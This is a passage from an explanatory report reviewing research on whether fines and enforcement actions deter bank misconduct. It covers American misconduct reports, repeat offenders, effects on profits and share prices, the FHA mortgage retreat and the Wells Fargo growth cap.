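Even if ASIC missed a large share of misconduct, its case count would still have tracked the trend as long as that share stayed the same every year, because difference-in-differences cancels out anything constant. But nobody knows whether it did, and with so few cases a year, a handful of extra negotiations would change the result. ASIC's choices also proved easy to change. The Financial Services Royal Commission's *Final Report* (2019) called for a different enforcement culture at ASIC, and according to a University of Queensland summary, Commissioner Hayne wanted ASIC to start by asking "why not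 litigate?" ASIC soon sued National Australia Bank, one of the country's largest banks, over a practice the inquiry had examined.

Dropping Australia, as the 2021 version did, avoids these problems but leaves only a simple before-and-after comparison.

### American reports of misconduct

Lund and Sarin looked for a trend in misconduct by counting reports of it from three sources, and the counts from all three rose. They did not count penalties, because the number of penalties depends on how hard prosecutors are trying.

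The most unusual source is the *suspicious activity report*, a confidential form that an American bank must file when it suspects a crime involving $5,000 or more. Most of these reports concern customers, so Lund and Sarin counted only those that named insiders, such as employees, directors and controlling shareholders. From 2012 to 2019, the number of insider reports rose at every agency that receives them.

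Banks might have become more careful about filing, because they can face heavy penalties if they don't. Their filings had risen sharply before, when the USA Patriot Act extended the duty to file to stockbrokers, although the rules for banks hadn't changed. Lund and Sarin give two reasons to doubt this explanation. Banks increased their compliance spending most between 2009 and 2012, so an effect of that spending should have appeared early and then leveled off. The increases in filings also began at different times, in 2012 for reports to the main regulator of national banks, in 2014 for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and in 2017 for the Federal Reserve.

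These replies show that one wave of caution after the crisis can't explain everything, but they don't rule out several smaller waves, which might well have reached different agencies in different years. Insider reports also aren't always about misconduct by the bank, since a report of a teller stealing from the bank would presumably count too.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a regulator that opened in 2011, keeps a public database of customer complaints. From 2015 to 2019, complaints rose for every type of product except mortgages. The CFPB checks that the person complaining is a customer but not whether the complaint has merit, and companies gave some form of relief in about 17% of cases. Lund and Sarin sorted the complaints by severity and found that moderate and severe ones had also increased. They argue that if complaints rose only because more people learned of the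 database, mortgage complaints would have risen too. This argument is reasonable, but they accept that mortgage complaints may have fallen because fewer borrowers were behind on their payments.

One of Lund and Sarin's examples suggests a different problem, that complaints may follow publicity rather than misconduct. Customers' complaints about Wells Fargo credit cards in the last three months of 2016 were nearly double those of a year earlier, during the scandal over accounts that the bank had opened without permission. Lund and Sarin take this as a sign that complaints track misconduct. But by their account the bank opened those accounts between 2011 and 2015, and its chief executive was answering questions about them in the Senate in September 2016. The surge came after the publicity, and possibly after most of the misconduct had ended.

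Whistleblower tips to the SEC also rose in nearly every year from 2011 to 2018. This series is the weakest evidence of the three, because the program that pays for tips began in 2011. Whistleblowers whose tips succeed can earn 10% to 30% of the money the SEC recovers, and law firms began advising potential whistleblowers. In 2015 the SEC also began pursuing companies whose employment contracts discouraged tips.

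Lund and Sarin acknowledge nearly all of this. They say their figures mix changes in misconduct with changes in reporting, and they claim only that part of the increase is probably real. They argue that three flawed measures from different people, all moving the same way, are more convincing than any one of them. That would be persuasive if the flaws were unrelated, but after the crisis banks, customers and employees all had new reasons to report misconduct, so every series would probably have risen even if conduct had stayed the same.

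In Arlen and Kraakman's theory, a good penalty makes firms look for wrongdoing by their own staff and report it. If fines had worked this way, reports about insiders would have gone up.

### Repeat offenders

Lund and Sarin also studied recidivism, using Brandon Garrett's registry of corporate prosecutions. They took cases against publicly traded companies in all industries from 2001 to 2018 and merged those that concerned the same misconduct, which left 348 cases against 272 parent companies. Of these companies, 51, or about 19%, appeared more than once.

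Repeat offenders accounted for 7% of cases in 2010, 28% in 2011 and 50% in 2015. Some increase is automatic, because companies had more time to build up a record by 2015 than by 2003. Lund and Sarin reply that this gradual effect can't explain a jump within one year. They are right, but the jump coincides with the start of a campaign against large banks. Prosecutors had brought only 34 cases against financial institutions from 2001 to 2007. Once they began bringing more, the same few large banks were bound to appear repeatedly.

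Some banks had several cases, including UBS in five different years between 2009 and 2015, and Barclays in 2010, 2012 and 2015. HSBC made three deals with prosecutors. In 2012 it admitted to helping launder money for drug cartels, paid $1.9 billion and received a deferred prosecution agreement. Soon after that agreement expired, it paid about $110 million in a second deal, over fraud in currency trading. In 2019 it paid $192 million in a third, for helping American clients evade taxes.

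The dates in these histories are when the cases were settled, not when the conduct occurred. The Royal Bank of Scotland had two cases in 2013 and another in 2015. The second 2013 case almost certainly involved conduct from before the first settlement, so it isn't evidence that the first penalty failed to deter the bank. To test specific deterrence, a researcher would have to count only offenses that *began* after an earlier penalty.

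A large company can also look like a habitual offender even if its divisions behave no worse than a small company's. If every division of every company had a 1% chance of prosecution each year, the chance of two or more prosecutions over 18 years would be about 1.4% for a company with one division and about 88% for a company with 20. Lund and Sarin recognize that large firms have more opportunities to offend, and that prosecutors may prefer famous targets.

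### Fines and the size of the firm

The repeat offenders paid more in dollars, with an average of $256 million against $122 million for companies that offended once. But they were far larger companies, so the fines were much smaller in proportion:

| Average penalty as a share of | Repeat offenders | One-time offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | 0.22% | 16.84% |
| Revenue | 0.55% | 19.28% |
| Market value | 0.42% | 19.67% |

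Repeat offenders also paid a smaller share of their assets or revenue for later offenses than for their first. Lund and Sarin suggest that companies may get better at negotiating, or that prosecutors have an upper limit in mind for what any company can pay. They conclude that even a record fine may be a cost of doing business for the largest companies.

The gap is so wide that it is hard to dismiss, though a few tiny companies with penalties close to their total assets could account for much of it. A share of assets may also be the wrong measure, because a penalty has to outweigh the gain from the breach. A fine can be a tiny share of a bank's assets and still be large enough to do that. For a bank with £1 trillion in assets, 0.22% is £2.2bn, nearly three times the £793m needed to deter the £100m sales practice in the earlier example.

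Lund and Sarin answer that harm tends to grow with the size of the firm, because a bank with 70 million customers can cheat more people than one with a few thousand. This is convincing for mis-selling by a whole branch network, but less so for misconduct on a single trading desk, which might earn about as much at a medium-sized bank as at a giant one.

Individual punishment was rare throughout. From 2001 to 2014, prosecutors made 66 deferred and non-prosecution agreements with financial institutions and charged at least one individual alongside 23 of them (35%), almost the same as the 34% for companies in general. They charged nobody in cases under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering. The Justice Department later told prosecutors in a memo to pursue individuals more often, but if anything they did so less often.

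Corporate prosecutions also fell by 29% between 2004 and 2014, while fines were rising. If misconduct did increase, the reason could be that companies saw less chance of prosecution, not that large fines don't deter. Lund and Sarin can't separate these explanations with their data. In *The Cost of Doing Business* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020), a summary of an earlier draft, they say they can't identify which parts of the enforcement system are failing.

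They still favor penalizing executives, and suggest making it a crime for a senior executive to knowingly let subordinates break the law. They oppose Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposal to punish executives who were merely negligent, partly because it might make executives too cautious or drive good ones away from large companies. Their recommendations rest more on theory than on their data, which don't compare companies whose executives faced charges with companies whose executives didn't.

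### How both studies could be right

The British sample consists mostly of small financial firms, while the American prosecutions mostly involve large public companies, many of them outside finance. Small British firms could have become more careful while the biggest American banks changed little. The penalties would help explain the difference, because small firms often lost their right to do business while large ones paid a fraction of a percent of their assets. This account fits the evidence from both countries, but neither study tested it.

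Firms with an earlier penalty made up about 5% of the British firms caught from 2006 to 2010 and 15% from 2011 to 2016. Ashton and colleagues treat recaptures as a sign of how well regulators detect misconduct, so they take the increase to mean better detection and, with fewer cases overall, more deterrence. Lund and Sarin treat a similar rise in the United States as a sign that penalties don't work. We can't tell from these counts alone which interpretation is right, because they include only firms that reoffended and were caught.

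Some evidence from the rest of Europe favors deterrence. *Same rules, different enforcement* (Cumming, Groh and Johan, 2018) compared European Union countries that had adopted the same rules against market abuse but enforced them differently. Ashton and colleagues report that it found less offending where supervisors had more resources, punished more heavily and watched markets more closely. The design is sensible, but it covers only market abuse, and countries that spend more on enforcement probably differ in other ways that affect how firms behave.

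### The data that would settle it

Lund and Sarin's main recommendation is that the US government measure corporate crime the way it measures other crime. For ordinary crime, it interviews about 160,000 people a year as well as using police records. They propose an equivalent survey of compliance officers, with full anonymity and a promise that prosecutors won't use the answers. They also want prosecutors to record cases they suspected but didn't pursue.

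Firms already hold much of the information. *The frequency of corporate misconduct* examined confidential internal records from several large multinational companies and found that public enforcement statistics greatly understate serious misconduct. Such records could show when an offense began, which settlement dates and penalty notices do not reliably reveal. But a company that looks harder for misconduct will record more of it.

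Random inspection would avoid that weakness. Suppose a regulator checked 1,000 randomly chosen sales at each bank every year, using the same standard each time. If the share of improper sales at a bank fell from 5% to 3%, samples of that size would usually be enough to distinguish the fall from chance. The result wouldn't depend on who chose to complain or on which banks prosecutors were pursuing. Random inspection would work well for mis-selling but badly for benchmark rigging, where the evidence may be in a conversation that no file records. To attribute a fall to fines, researchers would still have to compare fined banks with similar banks that weren't fined.

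## What fined banks did next

Industry-wide counts of offenders do not separate banks that paid penalties from banks that only saw others penalized. Other researchers have tracked the fined banks through their accounts, share prices and lending.

### Whether fines hurt

A fine can't deter a bank that barely notices it, and people disagree about how much fines affect banks. Latest Thinking's *What Is the Impact of Financial Penalties on the Performance* describes one camp that believes penalties obstruct the banking sector and another that considers them just another cost of doing business.

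Köster and Pelster (2017), in *Financial Penalties and Bank Performance*, examined 671 penalties that 68 listed banks paid between 2007 and 2014. Larger penalties were associated with lower pre-tax profits but had no clear relationship with after-tax profits. They attribute the difference to tax savings, because banks can deduct some penalties from taxable income.

Tax deductions can't be the whole explanation. At a tax rate of 25%, a fully deductible fine of £100m still reduces after-tax profit by £75m. The fines may have reduced after-tax profits by too little for the study to detect. The pair's conference slides, *Financial penalties and the systemic risk of banks* (2017), report that after-tax profits fell at European banks.

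*Do Banks Profit from Failing to Control Money Laundering?* (Ferwerda and Zwiers, 2022) covers 713 penalties, totaling $227 billion, that 36 international banks paid between 2006 and 2019. For a bank of average size, an extra $1.57 billion in penalties was associated with a drop in same-year profits of about $1.08 billion before tax and $690 million after tax. Ferwerda and Zwiers conclude that fines reduce profits by less than the amount fined.

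This could mean that banks made back some of the money, or it could reflect when they recorded the penalties. Banks often record the cost of a penalty in the years before they pay it, so part of the loss falls outside the year Ferwerda and Zwiers examined.

The results also differed by type of misconduct. Penalties for a bank's own actions, such as rigging interest rates or misleading investors, were associated with lower profits. Penalties for weak controls against money laundering were associated with higher after-tax profits and faster deposit growth. For an average-sized bank, a money-laundering fine of about $305 million was associated with after-tax profits estimated to be about $105 million higher.

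Ferwerda and Zwiers suggest that these fines may be too small, or that the publicity may even attract money launderers, but they couldn't test either idea. A simpler explanation is that growth led to the fines. A bank that takes on customers quickly and checks them badly will probably have growing deposits, good profits and, eventually, a money-laundering fine. The average bank paid $26 million a year in such penalties, but the largest yearly figure was $5.1 billion, so a few cases could also account for much of the result.

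The researchers tried to address reverse causation for penalties in general by using an *instrumental variable*, a factor that affects profits only by changing the size of the fines. They chose election years, on the theory that governments punish banks to win votes. With the instrument, the estimated damage to profits grew but was no longer statistically significant. Election years predicted fines only weakly, so this check doesn't add much evidence.

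*Implications of bank misconduct costs for bank equity returns and valuations* (Busetto, Gardó and Klaus, 2019), an analysis for the European Central Bank, estimated that euro area banks' net income could have been a third higher over the previous decade without misconduct costs.

### Why a share price can rise when a bank settles

Köster and Pelster also found that share prices tended to rise when banks announced penalties. They measured *abnormal returns*, the part of a share's price movement that the wider market doesn't explain. In their view, investors were pleased that the cases were closed and that the penalties were smaller than the banks' gains from the misconduct.

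A bank's shares can rise on the day it settles even if the case has caused a heavy loss overall, because investors usually know about the case long before. Suppose a bank is worth £50bn just before news of an investigation breaks. Investors think penalties of £1bn and £3bn are equally likely, so they expect £2bn on average, and the bank's value falls to £48bn. When the bank settles for £1.6bn, its value rises to £48.4bn, which is still £1.6bn less than before the news.

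| Stage | Penalty investors expect | Value of the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Before the investigation | £0 | £50bn |
| News of the investigation | £2bn | £48bn |
| Settlement | £1.6bn | £48.4bn |

A researcher who looks only at the day of the settlement will record a gain of 0.8%. Over the whole episode, shareholders lost 3.2%.

Investors may also value the certainty that a settlement brings. Until a bank settles, they can't rule out a much larger penalty, and managers spend their time on the case. Brož and Kočenda (2021), in *Mortgage-Related Bank Penalties and Systemic Risk among U.S. Banks*, estimated long-term risk across the banking system from how swings in one bank's share price spread to others. This risk tended to rise after a possible mortgage penalty first became public and fall after the bank settled.

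Accounting rules bring the cost forward too. A *provision* is an amount a bank deducts from its profits when it expects to pay a cost and can estimate it. If the bank in the example sets aside £1.5bn during the investigation, the settlement adds only £100m to its reported costs, even though newspapers report a £1.6bn penalty.

*Accounting for Wrongdoing* (Fernández de Bilbao, 2025) examines 29 large listed banks from 2011 to 2022. Banks recorded provisions before the penalties became public, and these provisions indicated how large the penalties would be. Share prices fell when banks disclosed misconduct costs in their quarterly results. Penalty announcements moved share prices only when the bank had not already disclosed such costs.

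This helps explain why studies of share prices disagree. Busetto and colleagues studied fines of at least $100 million at eight euro area banks between 2008 and 2019. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in misconduct costs went with a fall of 0.2 standard deviations in share returns, about the same as for bad loans. They acknowledge that they dated each cost by its settlement and couldn't tell how much investors had already expected. Köster and Pelster report in their slides that the positive reaction to penalties appeared at US banks but not at European ones, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

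The answer also depends on the period researchers examine. Brož (2024), in *The impact of announcements of regulatory and law enforcement penalties*, studied nearly 600 penalties on banks operating in the US from 2000 to 2022. Share prices rose on the day of the announcement and fell days later. This pattern is odd, because investors who react correctly to public news shouldn't need the extra days, but it shows that one-day reactions are a poor guide to what a penalty costs.

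The share price reaction can't show whether the misconduct was profitable. The bank in the example gains £400m in value on settlement whether the practice had earned it £1bn or £5bn, because those profits were already in the share price. Köster and Pelster may be right to suggest that penalties were smaller than the gains, but they would need an estimate of the gains to support this.

So fines do cost shareholders money, and most of the loss comes before the date people look for it. Whether the loss changed how banks behaved depends on the people running them, who may bear very little of it, as in the earlier example of the executive with a £1m bonus.

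### Whether risky banks simply get caught more

*Financial misconduct and bank risk-taking* (Altunbaş, Thornton and Uymaz, 2025) found that US banks that faced enforcement actions for misconduct took more risk, on several measures. According to Bangor University's *Stricter oversight needed as financial misconduct drives risk-taking in banking*, the study covered nearly 1,000 listed banks from 1998 to 2023 and also linked class-action lawsuits to risk. Even one enforcement action was associated with higher risk, and several with higher risk still. Uymaz concluded from this that there appeared to be no deterrent effect.

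The same pattern could arise even if penalties had no effect. In a hypothetical group of 100 risky banks and 100 cautious ones, no bank changes its behavior. In each of two periods, regulators have a 20% chance of catching each risky bank and a 5% chance of catching each cautious one.

| Enforcement actions | Risky banks | Cautious banks | Share that are risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 90.25 | 41% |
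| One | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |
| Two | 4 | 0.25 | 94% |

Banks with two enforcement actions are riskier on average than banks with one, which are riskier than banks with none, but the actions did not cause these differences. The pattern could remain even if penalties made the risky banks a little safer.

There is direct evidence of this kind of selection. *Bank safety culture, risk taking and misconduct* reports that banks with a growth-oriented, risk-taking culture were more likely to receive enforcement actions, while banks with a safety-oriented culture were less likely to. The paper uses the culture of the bank's home state as an instrument to support the claim that culture came first.

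Altunbaş and colleagues say their result holds under methods meant to correct for reverse causation. The simplest of these compares each bank with its own past, which removes any difference between banks that stays the same over time. It doesn't correct for a bank recently becoming more aggressive, which would lead it both to take more risk and to attract more penalties. Altunbaş and colleagues also found a weaker link between penalties and risk at banks with larger and more independent boards, and some evidence of a stronger one at banks with powerful chief executives. Good boards may restrain a bank after a penalty, or well-governed banks may have been less reckless to begin with.

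The measures of risk cause a further problem. In an earlier study of 960 banks, Altunbas, Thornton and Uymaz (2021), in *Money laundering and bank risk*, linked money-laundering enforcement to higher risk. One of their measures, as Fernández de Bilbao describes the work, was the *z-score*:

z = (return on assets + capital ÷ assets) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets

A lower score means the bank is closer to failure. A bank with a return of 1%, capital of 9% and a standard deviation of 1% scores 10. If it pays a penalty of 0.5% of its assets, its capital falls to 8.5% and its score to 9.5, so it counts as riskier even though its loans haven't changed.

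Köster and Pelster's slides report that penalties moved banks closer to default but had no significant link with their risk-taking. Their later paper, *Financial penalties and banks' systemic risk*, also found that penalties left banks more exposed to a system-wide crisis. They concluded that fines don't seem powerful enough to change a bank's general attitude to risk. Their findings contradict those of Altunbaş and colleagues on whether fined banks chose more risk, but neither team found that fines made banks more cautious.

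Risk is also different from misconduct, since a bank can make reckless loans lawfully or rig a benchmark while holding very safe assets. Köster and Pelster point out that illegal practices don't appear on a balance sheet.

One study, by D'Avino and Tselika (2024), does look at misconduct itself. According to Fernández de Bilbao's summary, they used the details in each penalty announcement to date the case by the years in which the bank committed the misconduct. This addresses a problem in the American figures on repeat offenders, where a "second offense" may have happened before the first penalty. They found that sanctions reduced the probability of future misconduct, both at the sanctioned bank and at other banks.

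This is the best evidence so far that penalties improved conduct, but like any dataset of this kind, it is limited by the fact that misconduct often takes years to come to light. If the typical delay is six years, a dataset that ends in 2020 will contain few cases that began after 2014, however banks behaved. Those years also followed the largest fines, so researchers who don't allow for the delay will tend to find that big penalties worked even if they didn't.

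Fined banks also changed their boards. Cotugno and colleagues studied Italian banks between 2009 and 2015 and found that sanctioned banks replaced more of their directors, shrank their boards and tended to appoint better-educated members in the year the sanction became public. Fernández de Bilbao also summarizes this research. A new board may behave better, or the bank may have changed it only to show that it was responding.

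### When the fine itself changes lending

Paying a penalty reduces a bank's *capital*, the shareholders' money that absorbs its losses. A bank left with little capital can shrink, so that the remaining capital covers a smaller business, or take more risk in the hope of earning the money back. Taking more risk is tempting because shareholders keep the gains if the gamble succeeds, while creditors or the government bear part of the loss if the bank fails. Shavell's judgment-proof firm faces much the same incentive.

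British banks seem to have taken the second option with mortgages. Tracey and Sowerbutts (2018), in *Bank capital and risk-taking*, studied the 23 largest lenders in the UK from 2010 to 2017. Provisions for misconduct reduced the banks' capital, which led them to take more risk on new mortgages by lending more relative to the value of the home. Someone who borrows £190,000 to buy a £200,000 house has a *loan-to-value ratio* of 95%, and if house prices fall by just over 5%, the house is worth less than the loan.

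It is usually hard to tell whether low capital causes risky lending or the reverse. Tracey and Sowerbutts used provisions as an instrument for capital, because a provision made in 2014 for insurance sold in 2006 has little to do with the mortgages the bank is offering in 2014. In an earlier version of the paper, Tracey, Schnittker and Sowerbutts report strong support for the assumption that provisions were connected with risk-taking only through capital. That assumption could still be wrong if banks that mis-sold insurance were aggressive lenders throughout, but the gap of several years makes this design much more convincing than a comparison of fined and unfined banks.

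The finding is about losing capital, so a bank that lost the same amount on bad loans would presumably react in the same way. It means that a fine can reduce one kind of harm while adding to another, though not that the banks mis-sold more insurance.

Other banks slowed their lending. Fernández de Bilbao reports that Guerello and colleagues found sanctions slowed loan growth at Italian banks, though the effect was smaller or insignificant at banks sanctioned only once. He also reports that Danisewicz and colleagues traced lower income growth and higher unemployment in the United States to the reduced lending that followed severe enforcement actions. Many of those actions were orders to repair a weak bank, which restrict lending more directly than a fine does.

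### Taking more care or doing less

A firm that faces liability can take more care, doing the same amount of business with fewer breaches, or it can reduce its *activity level*, doing less of that business. Similarly, a motorist who fears accidents can drive more slowly or less often.

The two responses can look identical at the fined bank. Suppose it makes 10,000 loans a year and 2% of them break the rules.

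| | Loans made | Improper loans |
|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 10,000 | 200 |
| The bank halves its error rate | 10,000 | 100 |
| The bank halves its lending | 5,000 | 100 |
| The bank halves its lending, and rivals with a 3% error rate make 3,000 of the missing loans | 8,000 | 190 |

In every case, improper loans at the fined bank fall from 200 to 100. But in the last row the total hardly changes, and 2,000 people can't get a loan.

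Doing less is sometimes the right response. Customers are better off, for example, when a bank stops selling insurance to people who could never claim on it. Cutting back becomes a problem when the business is useful and the bank receives only part of the benefit. A bank that declines to make a mortgage loan loses its profit on the loan, while the borrower may lose the chance to buy a home.

### The retreat from FHA mortgages

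The best-documented case of banks cutting back is in American mortgage lending. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures lenders against losses on home loans with small down payments, mostly to first-time and lower-income buyers. Approved lenders can decide for themselves whether a loan qualifies, but they must certify that they followed the FHA's rules.

Starting in 2011, the government sued lenders for certifying loans that broke those rules. It used the False Claims Act, an 1863 law against defrauding the government that makes violators pay three times the damage plus a penalty for each false claim. The Justice Department blamed such lending for large losses to the FHA's insurance fund, which in 2013 needed money from the Treasury for the first time. The department described the law as a way to recover the losses and deter others from similar misconduct.

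In *Government Litigation Risk and the Decline in Low-Income Mortgage Lending* (2024), Frame, Gerardi and colleagues counted 31 lenders that paid more than $5 billion in total, nearly all from the largest 5% of FHA lenders. They compared those large lenders with smaller ones before and after 2012, when the big settlements began.

The largest banks cut their FHA lending for home purchases by more than 75%. Large banks that the government had sued made over 30% of these loans in 2011 and less than 5% in 2017. Their ordinary mortgage lending didn't fall in the same way, so they weren't just leaving the mortgage business.

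In a 2025 version of the paper, Frame and colleagues estimate that *shadow banks*, which make loans but don't take deposits, filled about 60% of the gap left by large banks. To measure what remained, they compared counties by the share of FHA loans that large banks had made. A county that had relied entirely on large banks would have lost 19.6% of its FHA lending relative to a county that hadn't used them at all. Large banks' average share was 39%, so a typical county would have lost closer to 8%. Lower-income buyers also received a smaller share of all mortgages in counties that had relied more on large banks, especially in rural areas with few other lenders.

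Frame and colleagues found no significant change in borrowers' credit scores, debt relative to income, or early defaults in the exposed counties. If the lawsuits had made lending more careful, at least one of these should have improved. The loan officers serving FHA borrowers had slightly worse disciplinary records than before, because some of the small lenders that moved in employed more people with a history of misconduct.

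The comparison can miss a nationwide improvement. If the lawsuits frightened lenders across the country into checking loans more carefully, loan quality would have risen equally in exposed and unexposed counties, and the comparison would show no effect. Early defaults are also an imperfect measure of fraud, as Frame and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence that nobody took more care is therefore weaker than the evidence that large banks left, which is very strong.

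Something other than the lawsuits may have made FHA loans less attractive to large banks in 2012. Comparing FHA loans with ordinary mortgages rules out causes that affected both, but not a change specific to the FHA program. The timing makes the lawsuits the more likely cause, since lending in the two groups of counties moved together from 2009 to 2011 and diverged in 2012.

### Why the banks left

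Lenders complained that staying and checking their loans more carefully wouldn't have protected them, because they couldn't tell which errors counted as false claims. The government also estimated a lender's total liability by extrapolating from a few loans. According to Zhao's *Litigation Risk and Low-Income Mortgage Lending* (2024), the sample in the case against Deutsche Bank was 21 defaulted loans.

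Suppose a lender earns $1,000 on each loan and expects to pay $1,500 per loan in penalties. Extra checks would cost $300 per loan. If the rules are clear and the checks cut the expected penalty to $500, the lender makes $200 per loan and keeps lending. If the rules are so vague that the same checks cut the expected penalty only to $1,100, the lender loses $400 per loan and would do better to stop lending.

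JPMorgan Chase's explanation for its retreat fits the second case. After the bank paid $614 million, its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told shareholders that the settlement had "wiped out a decade of FHA profitability". Dimon had an interest in blaming the government, but the bank did retreat from FHA lending.

The lawsuits may also have punished the wrong lenders. The sued lenders' loans had defaulted no more often than other lenders' loans, and if anything slightly less often. The government may have targeted the largest lenders because a single investigation could produce a big settlement. If so, a bank couldn't have avoided a lawsuit just by making better loans than its rivals.

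Large shadow banks also faced lawsuits, but they kept making FHA loans. Frame and colleagues note that the big banks were diversified and had valuable businesses to protect. A bank can drop FHA loans and rely on its other businesses, but a company that only makes mortgages cannot. A small lender also has less for a court to take. The threat of lawsuits therefore shifted loans from the firms most able to pay for harm to firms less able to.

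The government backed down in 2019, when the Justice Department and the housing department agreed to handle most FHA breaches through administrative proceedings instead. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that Ben Carson, then the housing secretary, criticized "outsized liability from immaterial errors" and invited banks to return. Money recovered in FHA cases had already fallen from $1.6 billion in 2016 to $68 million in 2019.

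### Dropping customers and filing more reports

Banks face a similar choice about individual customers when they can be fined for money-laundering failures. Suppose a small money-transfer firm pays a bank $20,000 a year in fees, and the bank estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the firm will draw it into a $1 billion penalty. The expected penalty is $100,000 a year, so closing the account is cheaper than keeping it, even though the customer is almost certainly honest.

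More checks might make the account worth keeping. If $15,000 of checks reduced the risk to one in a million, the expected penalty would fall to $1,000 and the bank would still make $4,000. But if the customer paid only $10,000 in fees, the checks would cost more than the account brings in. Banks that fear these fines will therefore tend to drop small customers in risky businesses, such as firms that send migrants' wages abroad. Bankers call this *de-risking*. The customers may then move to a bank that checks less, as FHA borrowers moved to lenders with worse disciplinary records.

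Ferwerda and Zwiers found that deposits grew faster after money-laundering fines, so banks don't appear to have dropped customers en masse. But a bank with hundreds of billions of dollars in deposits could close thousands of small accounts without visibly changing the total. To measure de-risking properly, researchers would need to know which accounts banks closed before and after each fine, and what kinds of customers held them.

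A bank can also keep the customer and report more of what the customer does. It can face a heavy penalty for failing to report a suspicious transaction but is usually not penalized for reporting an innocent one. If a report costs $200 in staff time and a missed crime costs the bank $1 million in expected penalties, reporting makes financial sense for any transaction with more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of being criminal. If the expected penalty were ten times larger, the threshold would fall to 1 in 50,000.

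This *defensive reporting* can make the reports less useful, even though it looks like extra care. Suppose banks file 10,000 reports, 100 of which concern real crimes, and investigators have time to examine 5,000 chosen at random. They will find about 50 crimes. After a round of heavy fines, banks file 50,000 reports, 110 of which concern real crimes. Investigators still have time for only 5,000, so they find about 11. Better ways of sorting the reports would reduce the damage, but banks would still spend five times as much producing them.

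This account fits the jump in American banks' filings after the USA Patriot Act, which did not change their own duty to report. But the law followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, so bank staff may also have been more alert. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know what share of the additional reports led investigators to a crime.

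## Orders that restrict a bank, and their effect on its peers

A bank can settle a fine by paying it, whether or not it has fixed the problem, but a supervisory order stays in force until the regulator accepts that the bank has changed the practice in question. Until then, the bank may face limits on its business.

*The real effects of regulatory enforcement actions*, by Danisewicz, McGowan and colleagues, ranks the measures American regulators can take by severity. The mildest are promises by a bank's board, which regulators don't publish and can't enforce in court. Money penalties come next. Formal agreements and cease-and-desist orders are more severe because they can restrict what the bank does. The most severe measure short of closing a bank is a threat to end its deposit insurance. Severe orders take two to four years on average to resolve, according to *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions*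 (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2019).

Orders seem to change a bank's business more than ordinary fines do. The drop in local income growth mentioned earlier comes from a study by Danisewicz and colleagues of banks that operated in only one American county between 2001 and 2009. Growth fell by 0.7 percentage points after a formal agreement and 0.4 points after a cease-and-desist order, while money penalties and other mild measures had no effect. But many of the money penalties were for breaches such as faulty reports, so a fine of several billion dollars might well have done more.

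### What American orders changed

Delis, Staikouras and Tsoumas (2013) conducted the largest study of how banks respond to formal enforcement actions, *Enforcement actions and bank behavior*. They collected 6,177 actions that the three main US bank regulators took from 2000 to 2010 and matched 3,688 of them, at 2,658 banks, with the banks' accounts. They followed each bank from a year before the action to a year after and compared it with banks that had faced no action.

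The published version, *Formal Enforcement Actions and Bank Behavior*, focuses on actions about a bank's financial soundness. After these actions, the banks had a smaller share of bad loans and lower *risk-weighted assets*, but they did not have more capital. Risk-weighted assets are a total in which risky loans count for more than safe assets such as government bonds.

Regulators measure a bank's capital as a share of its risk-weighted assets. Suppose a bank has $8 million of capital and $100 million of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 8%, and a regulator orders it to reach 10%. The bank can raise $2 million from shareholders, or it can cut its risk-weighted assets to $80 million. The results suggest that banks mostly chose to cut their risk-weighted assets. As with the retreat from FHA mortgages, they reduced their exposure partly by doing less of the risky business.

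The actions had weaker effects after the financial crisis. They also seemed to improve a bank's capital ratio less when the regulator waited while the bank's finances deteriorated than when it acted early.

Some of the improvement might have happened anyway. In the 2013 version, regulators mostly acted against banks with unusually high risk-weighted assets, and those assets then fell to about the industry median. The comparison with other banks rules out a natural return to normal only if the other banks started out equally risky.

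The 2013 version also covered more kinds of action, and its results were less encouraging. Banks' risk of insolvency rose after actions about financial soundness, possibly because the regulators had acted too late. Actions about internal controls held back further growth in risky assets without making the bank less stable. Sanctions on individuals connected with a bank had no visible effect on the bank.

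The actions about internal controls are the most relevant to misconduct because they include money laundering and consumer protection cases. Even for these, Delis and colleagues measured risky assets, capital and profits, not misconduct.

### The Italian sanctions

Italian banks took longer to respond. In *Bank Stability and Enforcement Actions in Banking*, Caiazza, Cotugno and colleagues (2015) studied 302 sanctions between 2005 and 2012 that covered 3,588 directors and senior managers. The banks were no more stable in the first year after a sanction than before it, and they took at least two years to improve.

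This result can be reconciled with the American ones. The Italian sanctions targeted people, and Delis and colleagues also found no effect within a year when American regulators punished people. They followed banks for only one year after each action, so they would have missed any improvement in the second year.

The sanctions may not have caused the Italian banks' improvement, however. Caiazza and colleagues found that sanctioned banks had high credit risk and poor returns in the two years before the sanctions. Many might have recovered within two years anyway.

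### The growth cap on Wells Fargo

In September 2016, Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million over roughly 1.5 million unauthorized accounts (The WBK Firm, *The Federal Reserve Imposes Limits on a National Bank's Growth*). Almost a year and a half later, on February 2, 2018, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets.

In the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), officials said the bank had put growth ahead of managing its risks, so a cap on its growth fitted the offense. The bank could continue its existing business, including taking deposits and lending to consumers, but it could not grow until it improved its controls. It also agreed to replace four directors that year.

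The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) listed what the bank had to do before the cap would end:

1. Submit two plans within 60 days, one for better oversight by the board and one for managing compliance and operational risks.
2. Get the Federal Reserve to accept both plans, then adopt and implement them.
3. Have outside experts review the results, at first by September 30, 2018, and satisfy the Federal Reserve that the review was complete.

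A second outside review would then check whether the improvements had lasted. The board had to report on progress every quarter, and the Federal Reserve could add restrictions if progress was poor.

Wells Fargo's executives expected to finish the work the order required by the end of 2018, according to Banking Dive. The asset cap lasted until June 3, 2025, and the rest of the order until March 5, 2026.

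In *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment*, Levitt describes why it took so long. The bank had thousands of processes to check and kept finding new problems. In one branch, a manager looking into a customer's complaint found a pile of unopened deposit bags in a closet. The bank and the Federal Reserve also took months to agree on what "adopt and implement" meant.

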